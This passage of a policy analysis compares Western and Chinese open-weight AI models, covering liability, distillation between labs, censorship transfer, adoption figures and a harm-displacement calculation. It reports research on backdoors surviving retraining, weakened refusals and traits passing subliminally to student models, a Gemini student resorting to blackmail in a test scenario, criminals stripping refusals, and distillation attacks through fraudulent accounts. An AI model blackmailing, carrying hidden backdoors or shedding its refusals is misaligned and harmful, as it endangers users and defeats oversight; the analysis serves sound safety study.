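Licences make it even harder to win a claim against the developer. Many Chinese and Western open models use the MIT or Apache licence, and both disclaim liability for damage the software causes. A company that loses money because of a flaw in a free model it deployed therefore starts with a weak claim, wherever the model came from. The disclaimer wouldn't necessarily stop a claim by someone who never accepted the licence, but that person would still have to show that the developer was responsible, rather than the company running the model or someone who modified it.

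New European product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and let injured people claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts may have to decide whether this exemption covers a company that gives away a model's weights while selling access to the same model.

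A Western victim can usually sue a Western developer more easily than a Chinese one. The Western developer is more likely to have offices and assets within the court's reach, and an American court can make it hand over internal documents about what it knew. Winning a judgment against a Chinese company with no assets abroad may achieve little. Being able to sue more easily helps customers who use the developer's own service or pay it for support. It matters less when a bank runs a downloaded model itself, because a customer harmed by the model would normally sue the bank.

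It matters least for the victims of deliberate misuse. If a criminal removes the refusals from gpt-oss or GLM-5.3 and uses the model to attack a hospital, investigators may never learn which model the criminal used. Even if they do, the hospital would have to persuade a court to hold the developer responsible for a crime someone else committed with a modified copy.

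## How Western is a Western open model?

Many models from Western developers are derived partly from Chinese models. Some American companies build products on Moonshot's Kimi models, and Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on text generated by a Kimi model. Chinese developers have allegedly trained their models on text from American models too. Censorship has carried over from a Chinese model to one built on Meta's Llama, but in another test it didn't carry over to OpenAI's gpt-oss. Few Western developers publish enough for outsiders to trace what their models were trained on.

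### Chinese weights in Western products

Western models are most directly connected to Chinese ones when a Western company downloads a Chinese model and trains it further. Cursor, an American maker of coding software, drew criticism in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). Perplexity's R1 1776 counts as a Western open model because Perplexity is American, although DeepSeek did nearly all of the training. According to a count cited in Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, 69% of new adaptations of open models in February 2026 were based on Alibaba's Qwen, up from 1% two years earlier.

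A company that builds on Chinese weights inherits the model's behavior and may have to train some of it out. Cognition, another American coding company, built its SWE-1.7 model on Kimi K2.7. It says that K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns, so it trained SWE-1.7 to be more trustworthy. In one surveillance scenario, Cognition reports, K2.7 complied in all eight runs and SWE-1.7 refused in all eight. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference, but eight runs are too few to establish how reliably SWE-1.7 refuses. A model that complied a quarter of the time would still refuse all eight about one time in ten (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10).

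Retraining a model for another purpose may leave its political bias in place. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some Chinese models still gave answers that were politically correct by Beijing's standards after Japanese companies had retrained them. An American company that adapted Qwen to process insurance claims might well get the same result.

### Chinese teachers for Western models

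Developers can also train a Western model on a Chinese model's answers, without reusing any of the Chinese model's weights. This is called distillation. The model that produces the answers is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student.

According to its launch post, Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on data generated by "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5" to prepare it for reinforcement learning. Sequoia Capital also reports the independent pre-training and the use of synthetic data from Kimi K2.5. The fine-tuning took a small fraction of the computing. Most went into reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made over 30 million attempts at tasks and learned from its scores.

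Part of Inkling's design also follows DeepSeek-V3. A design is only a plan for arranging the network, so it can't carry over DeepSeek's censorship.

The word "including" suggests that Inkling had other teachers, which the post doesn't name. The formal documents disclose even less. Thinking Machines' model card lists "synthetically generated" data without mentioning Kimi, and the company's *Training Data Documentation* names no teacher either. Willison (2026) found "almost nothing of interest" in the data document, as he wrote in *Inkling*. A customer who read only these two documents wouldn't learn that a Chinese model had taught Inkling, although Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported it on launch day.

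Even one of the most transparent American models, Ai2's Olmo 3, was trained on the output of Chinese models. According to Google DeepMind, the answers used to fine-tune it came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1.

Sequoia offers a legal explanation for this. The terms of service for GPT and Claude prohibit other labs from using the models' answers in this way, whereas a Western lab can lawfully learn from a Chinese open model. OpenAI's gpt-oss also has a permissive licence, but it dates from August 2025, and labs usually want to learn from the strongest model available.

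### American teachers for Chinese models

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This evidence is fairly specific, but the announcement describes the records without reproducing them, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account of its competitors.

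More accusations followed:

- Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign yet, running from April 22 to June 5, according to Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.
- The accusation that Michael Kratsios made against Moonshot in July concerned Claude Fable 5, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claims about Kimi K3, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.
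- In September, three US security agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, as Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported.
- Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

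China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Calling distillation a neutral technique defends the practice without denying that it happened.

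Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate, and so do the US agencies, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They object to distillation done without permission and through deception. If the accusations are true, Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms to learn from Claude, while Thinking Machines learned from Kimi openly and lawfully. That difference matters for judging the companies, but it doesn't affect what a student model can pick up from its teacher.

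Nobody has shown how much Chinese models have gained from American ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't measure this. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, an invented figure, they would total 300 million tokens, or about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. That small share doesn't prove the effect was small, because well-chosen answers late in training can have a much larger effect than the same amount of web text. Sequoia thinks distillation explains a meaningful part, but not all, of Chinese models' lead over American open models.

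Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from banned topics. If so, an American model helped train Chinese models to censor. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, Inkling also learned indirectly from Claude, through Kimi.

### What a student can pick up

A student model can learn what its teacher model's answers contain. If the answers avoid discussing Tiananmen, the student may avoid it too, but a developer who reads the training data can find and remove those answers. Traits that aren't visible in the answers are harder to find and remove.

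In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that such traits could pass through data that looked unrelated, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of properly formatted numbers and trained a student model on them. After this training, the student was more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

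The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. This is probably because two copies of a network represent numbers and cats in the same weights, so training one copy to imitate the other's numbers also changes its output about cats. If the two networks had different starting weights, training on the numbers wouldn't change the output about cats in the same way.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile even between copies of one model. It appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt. With one LoRA setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those from training, but in only 13% when there were none, compared with 9% before training. This is reassuring about accidental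 transfer, but testers can easily miss a trait that appears only under particular instructions.

Weaker safeguards can also pass from one model to another. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusals of versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, then trained student models only on the altered models' harmless answers. The student models also became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

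Some traits can transfer between models even when they have different starting models. Google DeepMind trained an unfinished version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts, using Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 or another Gemini model as the teacher. It then measured how often the student resorted to blackmail in a test scenario and how often it doubted that the year was really 2026. On both measures, the student's score tended to follow its teacher's, but the two didn't match.

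When Gemini was the teacher, the researchers traced each trait to a small group of prompts, which for blackmail were 540 prompts involving role-play. Deleting those prompts made almost no difference, but replacing the teacher's answers to them with answers from Olmo's training data largely removed the trait. A developer who wants to avoid a Chinese teacher's censorship may therefore need to add honest answers about China as well as delete the bad ones.

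### Tests on Chinese teachers and Western students

DeepSeek provided one real example when it trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on R1's answers. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that the resulting model showed patterns consistent with censorship training, including suppressed reasoning on some topics. *R1dacted* also studied models distilled from R1 and, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), found that the censorship transferred. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because Llama and R1 have different starting weights. DeepSeek chose the training answers, and some of them may have been censored.

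The American AI company CTGT got the opposite result when it trained gpt-oss on financial tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. To measure censorship, it wrote 152 pairs of matching questions, one about China and one not, such as a question about the Great Leap Forward and one about the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI models scored the answers from 0 to 100. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post by the company's founder, cgorlla, reports a gap of about 45 points between DeepSeek's answers to the two kinds of question on the core political topics. Every student model stayed within one point of the original gpt-oss.

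This is good evidence that a company can use DeepSeek to teach a model a narrow skill without also passing on DeepSeek's politics. It is weaker evidence about general training like Inkling's, because CTGT's data contained nothing sensitive about China. Albergotti adds that the study covers only one pair of models and doesn't explain why the censorship didn't transfer. CTGT plans to try a Chinese teacher with a student based on a Chinese model such as Qwen, where subliminal learning would be more likely.

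Inkling's results suggest that later training can outweigh a teacher's influence. Inkling scored about 78% on the adversarial test, while its teacher, Kimi K2.5, scored 54.1%. Thinking Machines also trained Inkling to answer questions on topics that may be subject to censorship, and says the model did well on Cognition's test of this. Neither result isolates the effect of Kimi's data, because nobody has trained a version of Inkling without it.

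The kind of ancestry matters more for backdoors. SWE-1.7 began with all of Kimi K2.7's weights, so it could have inherited a backdoor that survived the retraining. Inkling received only answers, and a backdoor that does nothing on ordinary prompts would leave little trace in ordinary answers. Inkling's different starting weights also make subliminal transfer unlikely. A tendency to write insecure code could pass more easily, because the flaws would be in the answers.

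### What would count as good evidence of origin

The best evidence would be a model's full training data and code. Ai2 publishes both for OLMo, and Swiss public research institutions take the same approach with Apertus. Publishing the data lets outsiders search it for problems. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that researchers studying the influence of Chinese state media identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset.

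A developer can also digitally sign its model files so that users can confirm they have the version it published. This protects against someone substituting an altered copy on a download site. But a signature doesn't show how the developer made the model, and a developer can sign a file that contains a backdoor.

Finally, a developer should name every teacher model, say which version it used, and list the topics the model's answers covered. That would have let Inkling's customers tell whether Kimi K2.5 had supplied answers about politics or only about coding and mathematics.

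Few, if any, of the strongest Western open models meet this standard. None of the releases in Mozilla's survey disclosed enough about its data, and Thinking Machines named only one of Inkling's teacher models, in a blog post. OLMo comes much closer, but it isn't among the leading models.

Developers could make a model easier to check, without publishing their data, by releasing the raw version from before its behavioural training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* compares the raw and finished versions of Qwen2.5. After the researchers adjusted the raw version to match the finished one on harmless prompts, the two still differed sharply on sensitive Chinese topics. The same comparison on Llama 2 showed no such difference. Such a comparison could reveal censorship that a developer added or imported during later training, but not anything already in the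 raw model.

### Trust or checking?

Trusting a Western developer is reasonable for some purposes, since Western developers are easier to sue and less exposed to orders from Beijing. But even an honest developer can only vouch for its own work. Thinking Machines used Kimi's answers, for example, but doesn't know everything that Moonshot did to Kimi. If the data is published, outsiders can examine it without trusting the developer, though they might still miss a well-hidden problem.

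For refusals and political slant, a buyer can test the finished model and largely ignore its ancestry. Cognition's retrained Kimi might do better on such tests than a model with no Chinese ancestors. Ancestry matters more for traits that tests could miss, so a defence ministry might reasonably ask about it. But a ban on Chinese weights would exclude SWE-1.7 and still allow Inkling and Olmo 3. A ban that also covered Chinese teachers would exclude all three, but it could miss models whose developers kept their teachers secret.

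## Do Western releases replace Chinese models or add to them?

Western releases have probably taken little use away from Chinese models so far. Use of Chinese models kept growing after OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and again after Meta and Reflection released large models in October 2026. But the safety case for a Western release depends on what share of its users would otherwise have used a Chinese model, and nobody has measured that.

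### What the adoption figures count

Downloads are the most common measure. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, track about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026 they counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones. (Lambert campaigns for more American open models, and a large Chinese lead helps that case, but the counts come from Hugging Face's data.)

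A "download" here is any request for a model's files. A test script that fetches the same small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that copies Kimi once and serves ten thousand employees from its own machines adds one. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size, and those with over 100 billion for 1%, according to a summary of Hugging Face's summer report in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). We can therefore learn little from download totals about the large models that raise the most serious misuse concerns.

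The country labels are unreliable too. Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all downloads to models from individuals or loose groups with no clear home country. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American releases above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese models. One of these was the copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used to investigate its July break-in. Z.ai trained the model, but Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) calls it Nvidia's because Nvidia published the compressed version. A count by publisher would record that download as a user choosing an American model over a Chinese one.

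Another measure is how many new models people build from an existing one. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share of new adaptations in February 2026 at 69%. They count only public adaptations that name their parent model and have more than five downloads, and they exclude format conversions. This method shows which models people who publish their work like to build on, but it omits companies that fine-tune privately and everyone who uses a model unchanged.

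Hosted use is closer to what matters. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many hosts, publishes how many tokens each model processes. Its figures don't cover developers' own interfaces, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps or self-hosted models, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* points out. Token counts also give a lot of weight to cheap models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 processed far more tokens than any other model, but 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, reports that it took 5.2% of what OpenRouter's users spent on writing code in November, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 10.1% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

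In Mozilla's 2026 developer survey, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and 50% used both. These figures don't separate Chinese models from Western ones, but the overlap is a reason not to assume that someone who adopts a new model has dropped an old one.

### After gpt-oss

By most measures, gpt-oss was a success. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads a month after its release as gpt-oss had a month after its own. Much of that gap could be because Kimi K2 Thinking is far larger, so few people can run it. Lambert and Brand say that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion.

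gpt-oss was popular even compared with Chinese models of similar size. By late May 2026, the larger version had 37.8 million downloads, compared with 4.4 million for the most popular Chinese model between 100 and 250 billion parameters. The smaller version had 68.3 million, compared with 37.6 million for its closest Chinese rival. Some of those users would presumably have picked a Qwen model if gpt-oss hadn't existed.

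Chinese models kept pulling ahead anyway. Their lead over American models in total downloads was 23 million just before gpt-oss came out and 428 million by March 2026. The gap didn't close after that. According to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), Hugging Face counted about 2 billion downloads of Qwen models in 2026 by mid-August, 418 million of Google's and 227 million of Meta's. (This count covers more models than Lambert and Brand's.)

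A rising total doesn't rule out displacement, since Chinese models might have grown even faster without gpt-oss, but download counts roughly limit how much faster. OpenAI's open models had 79 million downloads by March 2026, while Qwen alone had gained 617 million since September. If every gpt-oss download had replaced one Qwen download, Qwen would have gained 696 million without gpt-oss, or 13% more.

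That limits how much good gpt-oss could have done by displacing Qwen, but it doesn't settle whether the release did good or harm. If 70 million of the 79 million downloads replaced Qwen downloads, 89% of gpt-oss's use would otherwise have gone to Qwen, and the release would have reduced harm even if gpt-oss was only slightly safer. If the number was 10 million, the share was 13%, and gpt-oss would have had to be several times safer to do so. The public data fit both numbers equally well.

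### After Beam and Muse Spark Open

Reflection announced Beam on October 5, 2026 and published its weights on October 16, the day after Meta released Muse Spark Open. The table shows weekly use on OpenRouter, in trillions of tokens, before, during and after those releases. The September row comes from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, and the October row comes from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026).

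| Week in 2026 | All models | Leading Chinese models | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 7–13 | 127 | 61.2 (48%) | 21.8 (17%) |
| October 5–11 | 172 | 86.7 (50%) | 19.0 (11%) |
| November 16–22 | 210 | 111.2 (53%) | 19.2 (9%) |

The November country totals cover only the nine most-used models, and the earlier totals probably do too. The American totals include closed models such as Claude. Within these totals, use of the leading Chinese models grew by 82% over ten weeks, and their share rose slightly. Use of models outside the top nine, which would include Beam and Muse Spark Open, also grew, from about 44 trillion tokens to 80 trillion.

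Beam and Muse Spark Open can't account for much of that growth. Neither was among the ten most-used models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the thirty days to early December. The tenth model processed 16.3 trillion tokens, while the leading Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017, processed 326 trillion, so no version of either American model had more than about a twentieth of DeepSeek's total. The only American open model in the top ten was a free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

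OpenRouter's figures may understate how much people use the two releases. Meta offers Muse Spark Open through six other hosting companies and says it can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers, where outsiders wouldn't see it being used. Reflection sells to government agencies that are unlikely to send their work through OpenRouter.

Amazon's Ergo had a stronger start, with 2.5 trillion tokens in about its first week. Use of DeepSeek's leading model fell by 28% that week, or about 30 trillion tokens. That is twelve times Ergo's entire use, so displacement by Ergo could explain only a small part of the fall. With swings that large, the effect of one new model can't be seen in weekly totals.

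Some evidence suggests that new models mostly add use. The investor Tunguz says each cluster of open releases on OpenRouter lifts total use to a new plateau, whereas pure replacement would leave the total unchanged. But OpenRouter's weekly total grew from about 7 trillion tokens to 210 trillion in a year, and a market growing that fast would reach new plateaus regardless of any one release's effect.

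Growth in the number of models built from Qwen hasn't visibly slowed either. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives in the summer, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. At 180 a day, the total would have reached about 173,000 by the end of November, and 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) puts the actual figure at more than 170,000. Six weeks is probably too short a time for Beam or Muse Spark Open to affect this count.

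OpenRouter could use data it already has to estimate how much Western releases displace Chinese models. It could compare accounts that started using Beam with similar accounts that didn't, and check whether use of Chinese models fell more in the first group. The estimate would miss self-hosted use, but there is currently no estimate at all.

### Who would switch?

Beam could suit companies and governments that don't want to use Chinese models or can't, according to Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*. A firm that reluctantly uses a Chinese model such as Kimi would switch to Beam. But an agency that isn't allowed to use Kimi has no Chinese model to replace, so it would use Beam instead of a closed model or for something new.

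Reflection's best-known customers look more like the agency. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reports that the company agreed in May to supply the US Department of Energy and Department of War. Neither department seems likely to have chosen Kimi otherwise. The buyers who care most about where a model comes from may therefore be the easiest for a Western developer to win and the least likely to be replacing a Chinese model.

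Developers who choose on cost are more likely to switch, because they have no particular attachment to Chinese models. About 60% of companies limit their AI spending in some way, according to a UBS report that 龙 describes in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Many now send only their hardest tasks to expensive models and route simple ones to cheap models, including Chinese ones. 凤凰网 reports list prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. A Western open model that costs about as much as GLM-5.2 and works better could quickly take over the simple tasks, since developers may only need to change their settings to reroute them.

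To replace a Chinese model, a Western release has to work better or cost less than what is available that month. In Reflection's own tests, Beam performed about as well as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already replaced with GLM-5.3 by the time Beam came out. Reflection also says Beam needs fewer tokens for the same work, which could make up for some of the difference.

Many other users would come from closed models. In July 2026, only 6.1% of American firms that pay for AI paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, according to data from Ramp, a business spending company (cited in Fortune, 2026). Some of the rest may run Chinese models on their own servers or through a large cloud company. Still, most American businesses that adopt Beam or Ergo are probably already OpenAI or Anthropic customers.

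Malicious users choose whichever model is most useful for an attack, and they can keep using weights that are already public. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing models, GLM-5.3 would still be as good at building browser exploits. Old models stay popular for years even among ordinary users. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that no model released in 2026 had reached the site's 25 most downloaded by August.

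### Working through the test

A release changes total harm by A·hW − D·(hC − hW), where A is the new use it creates, D is the use it displaces from Chinese models, and hC and hW are the harm per unit of use of the Chinese and Western models. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Users | D | A | hC | hW | Harm from new use | Harm avoided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, mostly displaced | 80 | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 40 | −30 |
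| Ordinary, smaller safety advantage | 80 | 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 18 | 8 | +10 |
| Ordinary, mostly new | 20 | 80 | 1 | 0.5 | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Malicious | 8 | 2 | 100 | 98 | 196 | 16 | +180 |

With D = 80 and A = 20, the release helps only if the Western model does less than 80% as much harm per use as the Chinese one. The release reduces total harm in the top row but not in the next, although the Western model is safer in both. If most users are new, even a model that does half as much harm per use increases total harm.

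The assumption that a Western model does half as much harm as a Chinese one is also optimistic for many uses. In the hijacking tests that included both, Western open models had no consistent advantage over Chinese ones. If a Western model did 95% as much harm as a Chinese one, more than 95% of its users would have to come from Chinese models for its release to reduce total harm.

Once someone has removed the refusals, the two models are nearly equally harmful when used maliciously. A Western model that was 2% less useful to malicious users would still add harm if more than one in fifty of them were new rather than switching from a Chinese model. The last row assumes that one in five are new, which is probably too pessimistic, because someone who wants an open model for crime can already download a Chinese one. With A = 0, the same eight units of displaced use would reduce harm by 16.

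But attackers rarely switch to a less useful tool. If the Western model were 2% more useful to them, hW would be 102 and the same switch would add 16.

Users who switch from closed models need a separate term in the calculation. Suppose a Western model has 100 units of use, of which 20 come from Chinese models, 20 are new and 60 come from closed models whose hosts' filters hold harm to 0.3 per unit. With hW at 0.5, the new use adds 10 units of harm, the switch from Chinese models removes 10, and the switch from closed models adds 60 × 0.2 = 12. The release therefore increases harm by 12, because of the users who left closed models. Careful businesses might add their own filters and be just as safe as before, which would remove the 12 and bring the net change to zero.

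### What a release does to Chinese developers

The test's assumption that people who stay with Chinese models are unaffected is doubtful, because Chinese developers can use a Western release too. They can study it, fine-tune it or train their own models on its answers, without needing accounts that an American company could close. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on answers from its own R1 model. Lambert and Brand count 4.6 million downloads of the resulting model.

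Small changes in how harmful Chinese models are could matter a lot because so many people use them. Suppose 2,000 units of use stay on Chinese models, each causing 1 unit of harm. If a Western release helped Chinese developers build models that were 2% more harmful per use, it would add 40 units of harm, more than the 30 it prevents in the table's top row. If those developers instead copied a better safeguard that cut harm by 2%, the release would prevent another 40.

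How much Chinese developers can learn from a Western release depends on how good it is. Moonshot can probably learn little from Beam, which trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by a wide margin on coding. It would learn much more from a Western model that beat its own, and such a model would also be the most likely to win over Moonshot's users.

Rivalry might also make developers release models sooner, with less time for testing. In the clearest example, Chinese releases spurred American ones. Lambert and Brand say a run of strong Chinese models in summer 2025 prompted the ATOM Project, the campaign for American open models that their report supports. It is harder to tell whether American releases hurry Chinese developers. OpenRouter listed Z.ai's GLM 5.4, MiniMax M4 and Alibaba's Qwen4 as new in the same week as Ergo, but companies prepare models for months, so Ergo is unlikely to have prompted any of those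 releases. A strong Western release could affect DeepSeek more directly, because its new policy sets looser conditions for models that are no longer ahead of the best open model.

### Banning Chinese models

Since few users switch on their own, a government could try to make them. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Unlike a Western release, a ban on only Chinese models could move users off them without putting new weights online, so A in the test could be zero.

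However, the ban would mostly affect the wrong people, because law-abiding American companies would obey it while criminals and foreigners wouldn't. It would also be hard to define because many American releases are adapted from Chinese models. A strict ban would outlaw Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, while a loose one would let companies keep using Chinese models under American names.

Brookings opposes a ban mainly on economic grounds. It compares Chinese models to Chinese electric cars, which punitive US tariffs have largely kept out of the country. Brookings says that American buyers got higher prices and less choice, American carmakers innovated less, and Chinese cars came to dominate other markets even faster. The last point applies well to AI models, since a US ban would not stop people in Africa or Europe from using Kimi. It might even push Chinese developers to try harder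 for those customers.

Brookings also expects American open models to spread widely if they match the best Chinese ones, because people will adopt the best model wherever it comes from. The popularity of gpt-oss among models of its size partly supports this. But Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* raises the possibility that people would still use American open models far less even if they were the smartest. Developers have built tools and more than 170,000 adapted models around Qwen, and a slightly better model doesn't replace those.

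Beijing could displace Chinese models more effectively than Washington could. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that if China stopped releasing its strongest models, existing products would keep working but gradually fall behind. Users everywhere would then have a reason to switch to Western models, even without an American ban, but attackers would still have the old weights.

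### Paying for American models

The alternative is to make Western models attractive enough that people choose them. Hedlin proposes an advance market commitment, in which the US government promises to pay any American lab once its open model meets set standards for performance and safety. Hedlin thinks the commitment must be tens of billions of dollars, which is plausible given that Reflection alone has signed computing deals worth $7.3 billion.

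This is the most promising of the proposals because the government could write the test into the standards. A performance standard makes a model more likely to win users from Kimi, and a safety standard lowers the harm per use. But if the government judged success by downloads, a lab would earn as much credit for a new user as for one who gave up a Chinese model. A demanding performance standard with a weak safety standard would also reward labs for publishing capabilities that attackers don't yet have. The safety standard would need to cover what the model can do after someone removes its refusals, as OpenAI's worst-case tests did for gpt-oss.

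Hedlin also proposes that agencies that benefit from customised or self-hosted models prefer American open models over closed ones. That could give a lab like Reflection steady income, and it may suit agencies that want to keep data on their own machines. But as Hedlin describes it, the preference would displace closed models rather than Chinese ones. It could affect Chinese models only indirectly, if the income paid for a better model that other people then chose over Kimi.

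Closed labs could also sell American open-model developers the right to train on their models' answers, an idea the investment firm Sequoia supports. Western open models could then improve without training on the answers of Chinese models, and at far less cost than developing the same abilities from scratch. Sequoia suggests selling only to verified companies, delaying access to the newest models and restricting the most sensitive biological and hacking capabilities.

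The limits on hacking and biology would matter a great deal, because buyers who publish their weights also publish whatever their models have learned. Anyone, including Moonshot, could download the resulting model and train on its answers without a fake account. If the limits worked, the sales could make Western models more attractive to developers who route tasks by cost and quality, while giving attackers little new help. If the limits failed, an American lab would have helped make a closed model's dangerous abilities public.
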